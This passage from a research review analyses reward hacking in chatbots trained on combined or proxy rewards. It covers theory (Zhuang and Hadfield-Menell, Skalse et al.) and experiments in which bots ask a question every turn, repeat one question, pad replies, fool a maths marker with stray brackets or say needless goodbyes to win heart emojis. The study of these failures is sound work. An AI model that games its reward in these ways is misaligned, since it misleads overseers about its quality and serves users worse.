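Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a system whose designer cares about several attributes of the world but rewards only some of them. More of each attribute is better, and all draw on the same limited resources. Their example is a content recommender. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designer rewards those two.

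Suppose the system starts at 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being. The four squares add up to 100, and the total value is 16. Training first raises the total, and if it passes through 5 for each attribute, the total reaches 20, the highest possible. But the rewarded pair, revenue and engagement, then adds up to only 10, so training continues. It ends with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and the other two at 0, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report the same rise and fall for every pair of attributes the designer might have rewarded.

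Revenue and engagement conflict throughout this example, since resources used for one can't be used for the other. This conflict determines the split of resources between them, at 7.07 each, but it does not help diversity or well-being.

Whenever training on an incomplete reward converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Suppose training had converged while diversity, an omitted attribute, was still above its minimum. Lowering diversity slightly would free resources that the system could use to increase revenue. This would raise the total reward, so training could not have converged.

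That need not be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a condition under which it must be one. For any level of value, the feasible states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Training on any incomplete reward then eventually brings the total value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. For instance, it holds if value and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, the value gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, and the cost of further growth never drops below some fixed positive rate. Diminishing returns also made the sum settle on a compromise when p was ½, so the same feature of the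 objectives that protects the scored components from each other can make the neglect of an unscored one worse.

Conversation partly fits the model. When a reply's length is limited, using more words on cheerful questions leaves fewer for information. Truth and cheerfulness conflict only sometimes, mainly when the news is bad, so a score that omits truth might do no harm in most conversations but a lot of harm in a few.

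The paper offers two remedies. If the system can hold the attributes the reward omits at their starting levels, any increase in reward is also an increase in value. The KL penalty is perhaps a crude attempt at this. Alternatively, the designer can keep revising the reward, each time including the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This reliably improves matters only if the system wastes nothing and changes slowly enough for the designer to keep up.

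Economists had come to a similar conclusion about employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test results. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and expression in order to drill the skills that appear in tests. In the paper's model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the best rate of pay for a measured task depends on what it does to the unmeasured one. If a measurement has no random error, the formula for two tasks comes down to

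rate of pay = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, respectively. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ measures how much effort on the measured task displaces effort on the unmeasured one. If displacement is complete, the ratio is 1, and if the tasks are also equally valuable, the best rate is zero. If the two tasks help each other, the ratio is negative and the employer should pay more than B₁.

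Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more extreme version for a building contractor. The client can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless with none of either. Among the linear contracts they study, the best is then a fixed fee with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will direct it where the client asks.

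A dialogue model has something comparable, because the model that training starts from can already hold a conversation. Using the score only to evaluate that model, and not to train it, corresponds to paying the fixed fee. Whether to train on the score depends on whether the unscored qualities rise or fall as the scored ones improve, which a developer can learn only by measuring the two separately.

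### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Could a developer hope for a combined score that is impossible to exploit? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that this is nearly always too much to ask. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

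where J is the average total reward that a policy earns. If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ the true reward, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers what the developer wants. An unhackable pair never disagrees in this way.

Their main theorem applies to finite environments in which the reward depends on the current state and action. Under this theorem, when the set of policies contains an open set (roughly, when it includes a policy whose probabilities can all shift a little in any direction without the policy leaving the set), a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is trivial, giving every policy in the set the same value, or the two rank all of the policies identically. The result still holds for just the policies that already do well on the proxy, or just the nearly deterministic ones, because both sets contain open sets.

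A small example shows why the condition is so demanding. Suppose a bot can give three replies with true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the proxy scores them 0, 0.6 and 1, which puts them in the right order. A policy that always gives the middle reply has a true value of 0.5 and a proxy value of 0.6. A policy that gives the best reply 55 percent of the time and the worst one otherwise has a value of 0.55 on both measures. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy value and lowers quality, so this pair of proxy and true quality is hackable.

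Yet successful training on this proxy does no harm, since the highest-scoring policy always gives the best reply. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. The theorem still applies to M_H, because a weighted sum of components is a reward function like any other. Combining components therefore cannot make M_H unhackable over a rich set of policies unless the sum ranks all the policies exactly as true quality does. "Less exploitable" has to be a claim about degree, which the theorem doesn't measure.

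The outlook is better with a finite set of policies. As long as at least two of them behave differently, any true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally valuable rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe. Rewarding it for the attic alone is not, because the proxy then ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Leaving things out of the proxy is harmless here as long as all the omitted things together matter no more than any single thing included. ELVIS, the email system with the flawed score, also chose from a finite set.

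A chatbot based on a neural network has infinitely many possible policies, because it can give each word any of a continuous range of probabilities. But the network has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are possible conversations, so it can't vary its reply to each one independently, and the policies it can represent will not normally contain an open set. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply. Skalse and colleagues show that infinite sets without an open set sometimes allow an unhackable proxy and sometimes don't, so a developer shouldn't rely on one existing.

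*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition that is closer to what a developer would worry about. It considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the model before training. Hacking occurs if the policy that scores best on the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that it is less strict than the earlier one. The three-reply proxy above passes this test because its best policy is also the best under the true reward. This is the natural standard for the claim about M_H, where hacking would mean that people like the bot less after training on the combined score than they did before.

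### Weights fitted before training

Regression also can only measure the correlation under the reference policy. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted their weights to conversations with bots that had not been trained on the score. *Correlated Proxies* points out that optimising a proxy can break the correlation that justified using it.

This can happen when components overlap. Imagine that people like a bot more for asking real questions, and that untrained bots end every question, and nothing else, with a question mark. Regression cannot then separate the effect of the question from the effect of the mark. It could put all the weight on questions, all of it on marks, or half on each, and the three formulas would fit the ratings equally well. Once training teaches the bot to put question marks after statements, the first formula gives these replies no credit for the mark, the second gives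 them full credit and the third gives them half. M_H contains three versions of word coherence, which overlap in much the same way.

Regression also can't show the importance of a quality that never varied in the data. If all the bots are about equally fluent, fluency can't explain differences in their ratings and gets little or no reliable weight. A developer might conclude that fluency is unimportant and drop it, and training can then ruin it without lowering the score. Conflict between criteria is itself a pattern in the data. Similarity and novelty may be negatively correlated across thousands of ordinary replies, but that is little evidence of how they relate in copied text with random words in it, which no untrained bot produced.

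Even small weights may not be safe, because the policy can collect the same reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies rewards that give some credit to a step towards a goal as well as to the goal itself. In its main example, reaching the goal earns a large reward but forces the agent to wait a long time before earning more, so a policy that maximises its average reward stays at the intermediate step forever. A support chatbot could face a similar choice if solving a user's problem earned 10 points, the next problem came 100 messages later, and each clarifying question earned half a point. Over 100 messages, asking questions would earn 50 points, compared with 10 for solving the problem. Several components of M_H, including its question score, reward things that are useful mainly as means to a good conversation.

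A developer can refit the weights on conversations with the partly trained bot, which amounts to the repeated revision that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. This requires new human ratings each time, which the automatic score was meant to avoid. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggested other precautions for training on M_H in self-play. The bot could talk to a different model or to a fixed copy of itself, or a second network could learn to tell the bot's conversations from real ones. Either change would make certain exploits harder, whether or not the components conflict.

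### Conditions to check in each case

Combination should make exploitation harder to the extent that:

- the components conflict on the exploit itself, in the conversations the policy trains on;
- the exploit loses more than it gains under the actual weights, even when the policy repeats it at every turn;
- the aggregation rule favours a compromise over the extremes, and the compromise is one that people like;
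- the policy cannot find a poor reply that does well on every component;
- qualities outside the score do not suffer as the scored ones rise;
- the weights still predict human judgements of the policy's replies after training.

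## Chatbots trained offline on a combined reward

Some members of the group behind M_H were training chatbots on a similar mixture in the same year. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques and colleagues (2019) wanted bots to learn from how people react during a conversation. They logged 14,232 exchanges between users and more than 40 online bots, scored each exchange automatically, and trained new bots on the scored log. Then 90 online workers chatted with the new bots and gave 718 ratings.

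The score was a weighted sum of seven components, most of which also appear in M_H. Five depended on the user: the sentiment of their messages, whether it improved, how much they laughed, how many words they wrote and how long the conversation lasted. The other two were the question score and the semantic similarity between message and reply. The weights were nearly equal, between 0.12 and 0.16.

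### Learning from a log

Training on a fixed set of past interactions is called offline reinforcement learning. The policy doesn't talk to anyone during training, so developers can check it before releasing it to the public. They had reason to be careful, since Microsoft had deleted a chatbot in 2016 after it learned to praise Hitler from its users within 24 hours. Live training is also slow and tedious for the people involved. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 review of the field, points out that a policy early in training would mostly talk nonsense to them.

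Jaques and colleagues started from Q-learning, which estimates a value for every word the bot could say next. This value, Q, is the total reward the bot can expect if it says the word and then continues as well as possible. Training moves each estimate towards

Q(word) = reward + γ × (highest Q of any word that could follow)

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The bot then favours the words with the highest values. Batch Q is this method applied to the log with no further safeguards.

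Taking the highest estimated value tends to produce an overestimate. If all 20,000 words in the bot's vocabulary were equally good, and each estimate had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest estimate would be about 4 points too high on average. In a video game with eight possible moves, it would be only 1.4 points too high. Real errors aren't independent, so these figures are only a guide, but a large vocabulary clearly gives the method many more chances to pick an estimate that is too high. The formula then passes the error back to the previous word, and from there to the one before it.

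Live training corrects such errors, because the bot tries the overrated word, gets a lower reward than it estimated and lowers its estimate. A bot that learns only from a log can't test its estimates this way, and they are worst for replies the log doesn't contain. *CHAI* (2022), a later paper on chatbots that negotiate prices, describes the problem as much worse in dialogue than elsewhere, because a network trained only on logged replies is unlikely to value arbitrary strings of words correctly. One of its remedies is to let a language model propose the replies and use Q only to choose among them.

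To fix this, Jaques and colleagues added a KL penalty, which they called KL-control. The starting model had learned ordinary language from Reddit conversations, so it gave implausible phrases a very low probability. At the strength the group used in 2020 (equivalent to a β of 2), raising a word's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 reduces the reward by 17 points, so an overestimate of a few points is no longer enough to make the bot say something bizarre.

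### A question at every turn

Without the penalty, Batch Q exploited the reward by asking a question at every turn and filling every reply to the limit of 30 tokens (words or punctuation marks). When a user asked one such bot what was up, its answer began "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting" and went on in the same way.

The reward that Batch Q exploited already combined seven components. The question component made up about a sixth of the total weight, and the other six did not prevent the bot from exploiting it. As with M_H, adding a question mark does not lower the other components. People get tired of a bot that only asks questions, and might then laugh less, write less and leave sooner, which would lower five of the components. But the logged conversations were with ordinary bots. If none of them questioned users in this way, the training data had no record of how people react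 to it, and so lacked the conflict between components that would arise in a live conversation.

The long replies probably have a different cause. No component rewarded the length of the bot's own replies, so Batch Q gained nothing directly by writing up to the length limit. Overestimation is more likely, because if Batch Q overestimates the value of some possible next word at every step, continuing always looks better than stopping. Combining criteria doesn't prevent this, since the error is in the estimate of the combined reward, which includes reward that no component would give.

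### A second study with a penalty on repetition

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, repeated the work with a larger log of 45,179 exchanges and a new mixture. They computed 30 candidate components and kept those that were higher for replies that users had voted up than for replies they had voted down. Conversation length failed this test and was dropped. The final mixture had eight components:

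| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of the user's messages | 0.10 |
| Laughter in the user's messages | 0.10 |
| Similarity of message and reply (sentence embeddings) | 0.15 |
| Similarity of message and reply (shared words) | 0.15 |
| Questions in the bot's replies | 0.10 |
| Sentiment of the bot's replies | 0.10 |
| Little repetition within a reply | 0.15 |
| Little repetition across the conversation | 0.15 |

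The two repetition components are what one would add to stop a bot from repeatedly asking the same sort of question, and they carry three times the weight of the question component. Yet people rated the new Batch Q at 1.15 out of 7 for diversity, just above the lowest possible mark.

The way the group measured repetition may be partly to blame. The components count repeated words but leave out stop words, which are very common words that carry little meaning by themselves. In one reply, Batch Q told the user "you want to talk to you about you" and then, twice, "you are so good". The whole reply contains "you" seven times. Standard lists of stop words include "you", so the components meant to discourage repetition would count only the second "good".

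### Ratings with and without the penalty

Both studies used the same five seven-point ratings as the work on M_H, so totals run from 5 to 35. The 2020 paper reprints the first study's ratings unchanged in an appendix and adds a rating for the starting model. The bots in the 2020 study started from a simpler model. Each figure below includes its 95% confidence interval.

| Bot | First study | 2020 study |
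|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.59 ± 1.76 | 16.03 ± 1.93 |
| Batch Q | 11.91 ± 1.58 | 8.70 ± 0.97 |
| Batch Q with cautious estimates | 11.07 ± 1.82 | 9.38 ± 1.31 |
| Q-learning restricted to words sampled from the starting model | 10.58 ± 1.55 | 10.17 ± 1.29 |
| KL-control with Q-learning | 13.98 ± 1.81 | 12.18 ± 1.59 |
| KL-control with Ψ-learning | 14.67 ± 1.82 | 11.30 ± 1.63 |

Ψ-learning replaces the highest value in the Q-learning formula with a smoother mixture of all the values, so that a single overestimate has less effect. The cautious estimates come from running the value network several times, with random parts switched off each time, and keeping the lowest result.

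All the bots below the first row trained on the combined reward, so the table is a fair test of the safeguards. KL-control with Ψ-learning beat Batch Q by 2.76 points in the first study, with an interval of about 0.4 to 5.2 if the ratings are treated as independent. The gap may actually be wider, because Batch Q's five ratings add up to 10.92, which suggests that its printed total of 11.91 is a misprint for 10.91. In the 2020 study, both KL-control bots again beat Batch Q.

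The other two safeguards did little. Cautious estimates made no clear difference in either study. Bots restricted to words sampled from the starting model also did badly, although this restriction resembles a KL penalty. Jaques and colleagues attribute the result to the value network, which drifts away from ordinary language during training despite the restriction. Its estimates for ordinary words become unreliable, so the bot chooses among them more or less at random. KL-control instead includes the starting model's probabilities in the values themselves.

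The starting model nonetheless beat every bot trained on the combined reward. Jaques and colleagues acknowledged in a 2019 footnote that training had raised the reward the bots drew from users but had not raised their quality ratings above the starting model's. The rating added in 2020 shows that the best KL-control bot of the first study scored 3.9 points below the starting model, and the interval for that difference excludes zero.

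The penalty therefore reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In the 2020 study, the Ψ-learning bot drew the most laughter and positive sentiment from its users but was still rated 4.7 points below the model it started from. By the later standard of comparing a trained policy with its starting model, this is also exploitation, though milder than Batch Q's. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the log was too small. The bots may have settled on a narrow range of exchanges that earned high rewards in the log, which would explain why they all repeated themselves more than the starting model did.

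### Single rewards against the mixture

The group also trained bots on one component of the reward at a time, always with the KL penalty, Ψ-learning and cautious estimates. These bots can be compared directly with those trained on the combined reward under the same penalty.

| Reward | First study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | 14.67 | 11.30 |
| User's sentiment | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| Questions | 14.71 | 14.05 |
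| Number of words the user writes | 13.70 | – |
| Improvement in the user's sentiment | 13.60 | – |
| Conversation length | 13.57 | – |
| User's laughter | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Similarity (sentence embeddings) | 12.43 | 12.85 |
| Similarity (shared words) | – | 14.60 |
| Bot's own sentiment | – | 12.05 |
| Little repetition | – | 15.48 |
| Users' votes on replies | 13.00 | 14.53 |

In the first study, the combined reward came third, behind the user's sentiment and questions. Sentiment led by 0.73 points, with an interval from roughly −1.6 to 3.1, and part of that lead is probably luck because sentiment was the highest of several noisy averages. The combined reward's 2.24-point lead over similarity could also be chance. These results show only that the combined reward was not clearly better than its components.

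The results for questions suggest more strongly that the mixture was not the main protection. A bot trained only to ask questions, with the penalty, got 14.71. Batch Q, which had six other components to balance its questions but no penalty, got at most 11.91. The question bot also got the highest fluency rating of all the single-reward bots in that study, 4.31, close to the starting model's 4.34.

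In the 2020 study, the bot trained on the mixture did worse than every bot trained on one reward. It scored 4.2 points below the bot trained against repetition, with an interval from about 1.6 to 6.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Differences between raters may be a better one, because each worker rated only seven or eight bots, and the eight single-reward bots may well have gone to one set of workers and the combined ones to another. The researchers also picked the mixture's weights by hand, trying three sets and choosing between them by chatting with the bots, so a better mixture of the same components could exist.

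A full test of the claim about M_H would compare bots trained on a single reward with bots trained on a mixture, each with and without the penalty. Jaques and colleagues report human ratings for three of these four kinds, but not for a bot trained on a single component without the penalty. That bot might have been even worse than Batch Q, in which case the mixture would have helped a little. The two studies do show that a mixture of seven or eight reasonable components is not enough by itself to prevent exploitation. The evidence for the penalty is much stronger, because the bots with and without it were trained on the same log and the same reward.

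### The penalty in larger models

Other researchers were using the same penalty on language models by September 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that runs with the same β could end up at quite different distances from the starting model. The researchers therefore set a target distance and adjusted β during training, raising it when the policy had gone too far and lowering it when the policy had stayed too close. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the penalised objective as the typical one for training on human feedback.

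A penalty has helped much more in some recent experiments than in others. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to follow instructions, and another model judged its answers against reference answers. The model won 26.3 percent of these comparisons before training, 44.2 percent after training without a penalty, and 52.8 percent after training with one. The effect was far larger on school mathematics problems marked by a weak language model. Without the penalty, a smaller model learned to fool the marker with stray brackets and invented formatting tags, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent. With the penalty, its accuracy rose to 55.5 percent.

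Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found no such benefit. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on general requests, using a judge that scored each answer without reasoning first, and used a much stronger model's ratings as a substitute for human opinion. They tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, as well as no penalty. At every weight, the judge's scores rose while the stronger model's ratings got worse. The results may differ from those of Ackermann and colleagues because the latter searched for the best penalty weight for each model and, in the instruction-following runs, stopped training early.

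Either way, the penalty doesn't correct the faulty reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" that limits how far the policy can move and therefore how much harm the reward can do. The penalty barely discourages exploits that are close to the starting model's behavior, such as using a common, friendly phrase.

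Meta found an exploit of this kind despite using both a combined reward and a KL penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of helpfulness, safety and the predicted chance that a user would respond with a heart emoji. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and hearts 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In live tests with at least a million prompts per version, the highest weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 28 percent. It also lowered the helpfulness score by 16 percent and led the model to say goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation.

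Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.0 percent at the lower weight and 2.8 percent at the higher weight. At that higher weight, the model answered a series of meaningless messages with one farewell after another.

A needless goodbye should score poorly for helpfulness. But Han and colleagues trained each component on its own set of prompts, so a farewell that earned a high score for hearts was not also scored for helpfulness. The conflict between components therefore affected the model as a whole, but not the score of any individual reply. Lowering the weight on hearts to 0.1 eliminated the repeated farewells and kept about a third of the gain. Han and colleagues also propose a gate that would reward predicted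 hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but they did not test it.

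## Single and combined rewards compared in self-play

The offline studies did not include a bot trained on a single reward component without a KL penalty. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained the same chatbot on each of five rewards and then on a weighted sum of all five, using training formulas that contain no KL penalty. They used live self-play instead of logged conversations, so the bot could try replies during training and receive rewards for them.

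### Five rewards and a fixed partner

The starting model was trained on 109,000 conversations from a Reddit forum for casual chat. It was then trained further by talking to a fixed copy of itself, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues had suggested. A random sentence from the Reddit data opened each conversation, and then each side spoke three times. Longer conversations tended to degenerate and go off topic.

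| Reward | How the bot earns or loses it | Weight in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Low repetition | Loses reward for reusing words from its own earlier turns, not counting stop words and question words | 0.50 |
| Questions | Gains reward if the reply contains both a question word and a question mark | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | Gains reward for text that fits cheerful emojis | 0.15 |
| Similarity | Gains reward for cosine similarity between the embeddings of the partner's message and the reply | 0.05 |
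| Low toxicity | Loses reward in proportion to the probability that the reply is toxic, according to a classifier trained on 160,000 labelled comments | 0.05 |

Saleh and colleagues standardised each reward by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, then added the rewards with different weights. Reducing repetition by one standard deviation raises the combined reward as much as increasing questions by two standard deviations or similarity by ten.

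All five rewards score the bot's own replies and, unlike the earlier mixtures, ignore the partner's reaction. A bot that keeps asking the same polite question will therefore lose reward mainly through the repetition penalty.

### Training on words and on whole replies

The simpler of the two training methods, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. After each reply, it adjusts the network to increase

R × ln(probability of the words in the reply)

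where R is the reward from that point to the end of the conversation, with later rewards counting for less. If R is positive, every word in the reply becomes likelier in that context, and if R is negative, every word becomes less likely. The method doesn't identify which words earned the reward. It has to sort this out over many replies.

Saleh and colleagues designed the second method, variational hierarchical reinforcement learning (VHRL), to make this easier. It uses the fact that their network writes a reply in two stages. An upper level first draws 600 numbers from a bell-shaped distribution that depends on the conversation so far. These numbers act as a rough plan for the reply, and a lower level turns them into words. VHRL rewards both levels by increasing

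α × R × ln(likelihood of the plan) + β × R × ln(probability of the words, given the plan)

where α and β set how strongly the reward affects each level. A bot can then learn to prefer a certain kind of reply without having to learn it one word at a time.

VHRL reduced repetition and raised similarity more than REINFORCE did, probably because both are properties of a whole reply, but the two methods did equally well on sentiment and toxicity, which depend more on single words. *A Mixture-of-Expert Approach to RL-based Dialogue Management* (Chow, Tulepbergenov and colleagues, 2022) later went further in working with whole replies. Specialised language models write several complete replies, and reinforcement learning only has to choose among them.

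### One question, over and over

REINFORCE outperformed VHRL only on the question reward. It quickly learned to repeat a single question, which earned the reward every time. The reward required a question word as well as a question mark, which ruled out the easiest exploit, adding a stray question mark, but a repeated question still scored as well as a new one.

People who chatted with this bot rated its diversity 2.45 out of 7. The paper gives its total across four such ratings as 9.80, the lowest of any bot in the paper. The VHRL bot trained on the same reward got 4.47 for diversity and a total of 14.14, the highest total of the single-reward bots. In a published chat, it asked what the user did for fun and what music they liked, but between those questions it made an ordinary remark, that it was "in the same boat".

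So the method that raised the question score less produced the better conversation. This fits See and colleagues' finding that people prefer a moderate rate of questions. VHRL may have done well partly because it failed to maximise the reward. If so, a longer run could have ended with the same repeated question.

The REINFORCE question bot also had the longest conversations of any bot in the paper, averaging 12.98 against 10.94 for the starting model, but people rated it the worst of these bots. Saleh and colleagues treat length as a sign of engagement, yet a developer who judged the bots by length would have picked this one. The conversations may have run long because people find it hard to walk away from a direct question, even a familiar one.

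Language models still learn related tricks in 2026. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small language model acting as judge learned to add needless clarifying questions and to repeat recent turns word for word. Filtering out some of the simpler tricks and adding a reward based on length led to new ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports policies that stack several questions in one reply. This happened in training on single replies and on whole conversations with a simulated user, so letting the reward model see the earlier turns did not solve the problem. *InfoPO* (2026), which rewards an assistant for asking questions that change what it does next, identifies a similar risk. A vague question such as "Could you tell me more?" might get a long answer and earn a large reward without getting the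 information the task needs.

### Ratings of the single and combined rewards

Saleh and colleagues ran two rating studies on the neural.chat website, one for the single-reward bots and one for the bots trained on the sum of the rewards. Online workers rated each bot from 1 to 7 for quality, fluency, diversity and contingency, which is how far its replies depended on what the user had written. The four ratings should add up to a total between 4 and 28. For the single-reward bots, however, the published totals are 1.2 to 1.6 points lower than the sum of the four published ratings, and the table gives both figures.

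| Reward | REINFORCE, printed total | REINFORCE, sum of ratings | VHRL, printed total | VHRL, sum of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 9.80 | 11.23 | 14.14 | 15.48 |
| Low repetition | 11.92 | 13.34 | 13.12 | 14.64 |
| Low toxicity | 11.98 | 13.44 | 12.82 | 14.32 |
| Similarity | 12.10 | 13.50 | 11.14 | 12.32 |
| Sentiment | 12.43 | 13.68 | 12.28 | 13.84 |
| All five combined | 13.84 | 13.83 | 14.49 | 14.49 |

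The starting model, with no reinforcement learning, got 14.27 in the study of combined rewards. It did not take part in the other study.

Combining the rewards appears to help both methods when the printed totals are compared. The combined REINFORCE bot beats the best single-reward REINFORCE bot by 1.41 points, and the combined VHRL bot beats the best single-reward VHRL bot by 0.35. But only the combined study's totals equal the sums of their ratings, so it is safer to compare the two studies using the sums. The combined REINFORCE bot's lead then shrinks to 0.15 points, and the combined VHRL bot falls 0.99 points behind the VHRL bot trained only on questions and slightly behind the one trained only against repetition.

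Most of these differences are too small to interpret. Saleh's undergraduate thesis, *Towards Social and Interpretable Neural Dialog Systems* (2020), reports that each study had 50 raters and that the ratings had standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3. With a standard error of 0.25 for each rating, the total of four ratings has a standard error of 0.5 if they vary independently and 1.0 if they rise and fall together. Two totals then need to differ by at least 1.4 points, and perhaps by as much as 2.8, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Saleh concludes that VHRL did not differ significantly from the baselines and estimates that detecting a half-point difference in a rating would take 145 raters.

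The repeated question had an effect large enough to detect. With REINFORCE, the combined bot scored 2.6 points higher than the question bot on the summed ratings, and its diversity rating was 3.67, compared with 2.45. The two bots had different raters, but a gap of 1.22 on a seven-point scale is at least about three times its likely standard error. The other four rewards therefore very probably prevented much of the harm that the question reward caused on its own.

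Combining the rewards may not have prevented all exploitation. The combined REINFORCE bot scored 0.43 points below the starting model overall, which could easily be chance. But the deficit came entirely from diversity, where the combined bot was 0.76 behind. It was 0.33 ahead on contingency and almost equal on quality and fluency. It was also less diverse than every single-reward REINFORCE bot except the question bot, even though half the weight in its reward was on avoiding repetition.

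The choice of training method made at least as much difference as the choice of reward. Saleh and colleagues trained two more bots on the combined reward. One used the offline Ψ-learning method of Jaques and colleagues and scored a total of 11.17. The other used a version of VHRL that trains the two levels of the network in alternation, without letting the word level adjust the level above, and scored 12.24. Across training methods, totals for the same five rewards ranged from 11.17 to 14.49.

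### The claim and the missing comparison

Saleh and colleagues wrote that combining rewards with "sometimes conflicting objectives" would let them show that the reward is "difficult to trivially exploit". They cite Deb's textbook chapter in support, as the paper on M_H does. Unlike that paper, they trained bots on the score, so their experiment could have shown the claim to be false. The improvement over the REINFORCE question bot is evidence for the claim, but the experiment can't show that conflict between the rewards caused it.

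A simpler possible explanation is that the bot learned to ask fewer questions just because the incentive was weaker. In the sum, a question earns a quarter of the reward it earns alone, and the size of each REINFORCE adjustment is proportional to the reward. Four rewards unrelated to questions or repetition might have had a similar effect.

The conflict is also narrower than it seems, because the repetition penalty ignores stop words and question words. It would discourage a bot from asking about football three times, but the bot could ask "What do you do?" at every turn without penalty. The penalty also covers only repetition of the bot's own earlier turns. See and colleagues, whose work the measure is based on, distinguished this from repetition within a reply and repetition of the partner. Saleh and colleagues report that the combined REINFORCE bot became more positive and less toxic,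 but they don't say how often it asked the same question.

Repeating questions does not lower a bot's score for low toxicity, the paper's example of a reward that is harder to exploit. Training on this reward reduced swearing from 1.5 percent of the starting model's replies to less than a third of that. But any bland remark also scores well. When a user called the toxicity-trained VHRL bot an idiot, it answered that it was in its sunroom a lot. The bot trained on sentiment said nearly the same thing in reply to "hello!".

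One could test the claim by training three bots with REINFORCE, giving questions the same weight each time. The first would be rewarded only for asking questions, the second for questions and low repetition, and the third for questions and low toxicity. The repetition penalty would have to count every word. The same people would rate all three bots and the starting model, and the researchers would count repeated questions. If only the second bot stopped repeating itself, conflict between the rewards would be the likely reason. If the third stopped as well, adding almost any reward would be enough. Saleh and colleagues did not train a bot on a combination of rewards that don't conflict, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities.

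### An earlier mixture for self-play

The idea of training a chatbot on a weighted sum in self-play was already a few years old. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, had two copies of a bot talk to each other for up to five turns and used three rewards:

- Ease of answering, with a weight of 0.25, is high when the reply is unlikely to provoke any of eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea".
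- Information flow, also 0.25, is −log(cosine similarity) between consecutive turns by the same speaker, so it penalises saying the same thing twice.
- Coherence, with a weight of 0.5, is high when the reply is likely given the previous turns and the previous turn is likely given the reply.

Information flow and coherence conflict because a bot can avoid repeating itself by changing the subject. The information flow reward uses a logarithm with no upper limit, so it keeps growing as consecutive turns become less related. Li and colleagues noticed that their bot sometimes drifted to less relevant topics, and described a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition.

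Li and colleagues compared the resulting bot with an older one that ranked candidate replies using a measure much like the coherence reward. Judges who saw single replies preferred the new bot 40 percent of the time and the older one 36 percent, which Li and colleagues did not consider a significant improvement. These judges found the new bot's replies easier to answer by 52 percent to 23 percent. When judges read whole simulated conversations, they preferred the new bot by 72 percent to 12 percent.

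These results are much more favourable than those of Saleh and colleagues, but the judges read conversations between two bots, the setting in which the new bot had trained, and did not talk to it themselves. The older bot had no reinforcement learning in simulated conversations, so the new bot's advantage could come from that training as much as from the extra rewards. Li and colleagues did not train a bot on any of the three rewards separately.

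Their bot also avoided the penalty on repetition. In one simulated conversation, each speaker kept cycling through the same three lines: "How old are you?", "Daniel", and "Twelve. What's your name?". The reward compared only consecutive turns by the same speaker, and these were always different.

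## Reinforcement learning against learned dialogue metrics

Many of the rewards in the self-play experiments were simple formulas, such as a check for question marks, and a bot could satisfy them by repeating one line. Tests since 2019 suggest that learned metrics are usually no harder to satisfy, even though they score the reply as a whole.

### Replies that ADEM overrates

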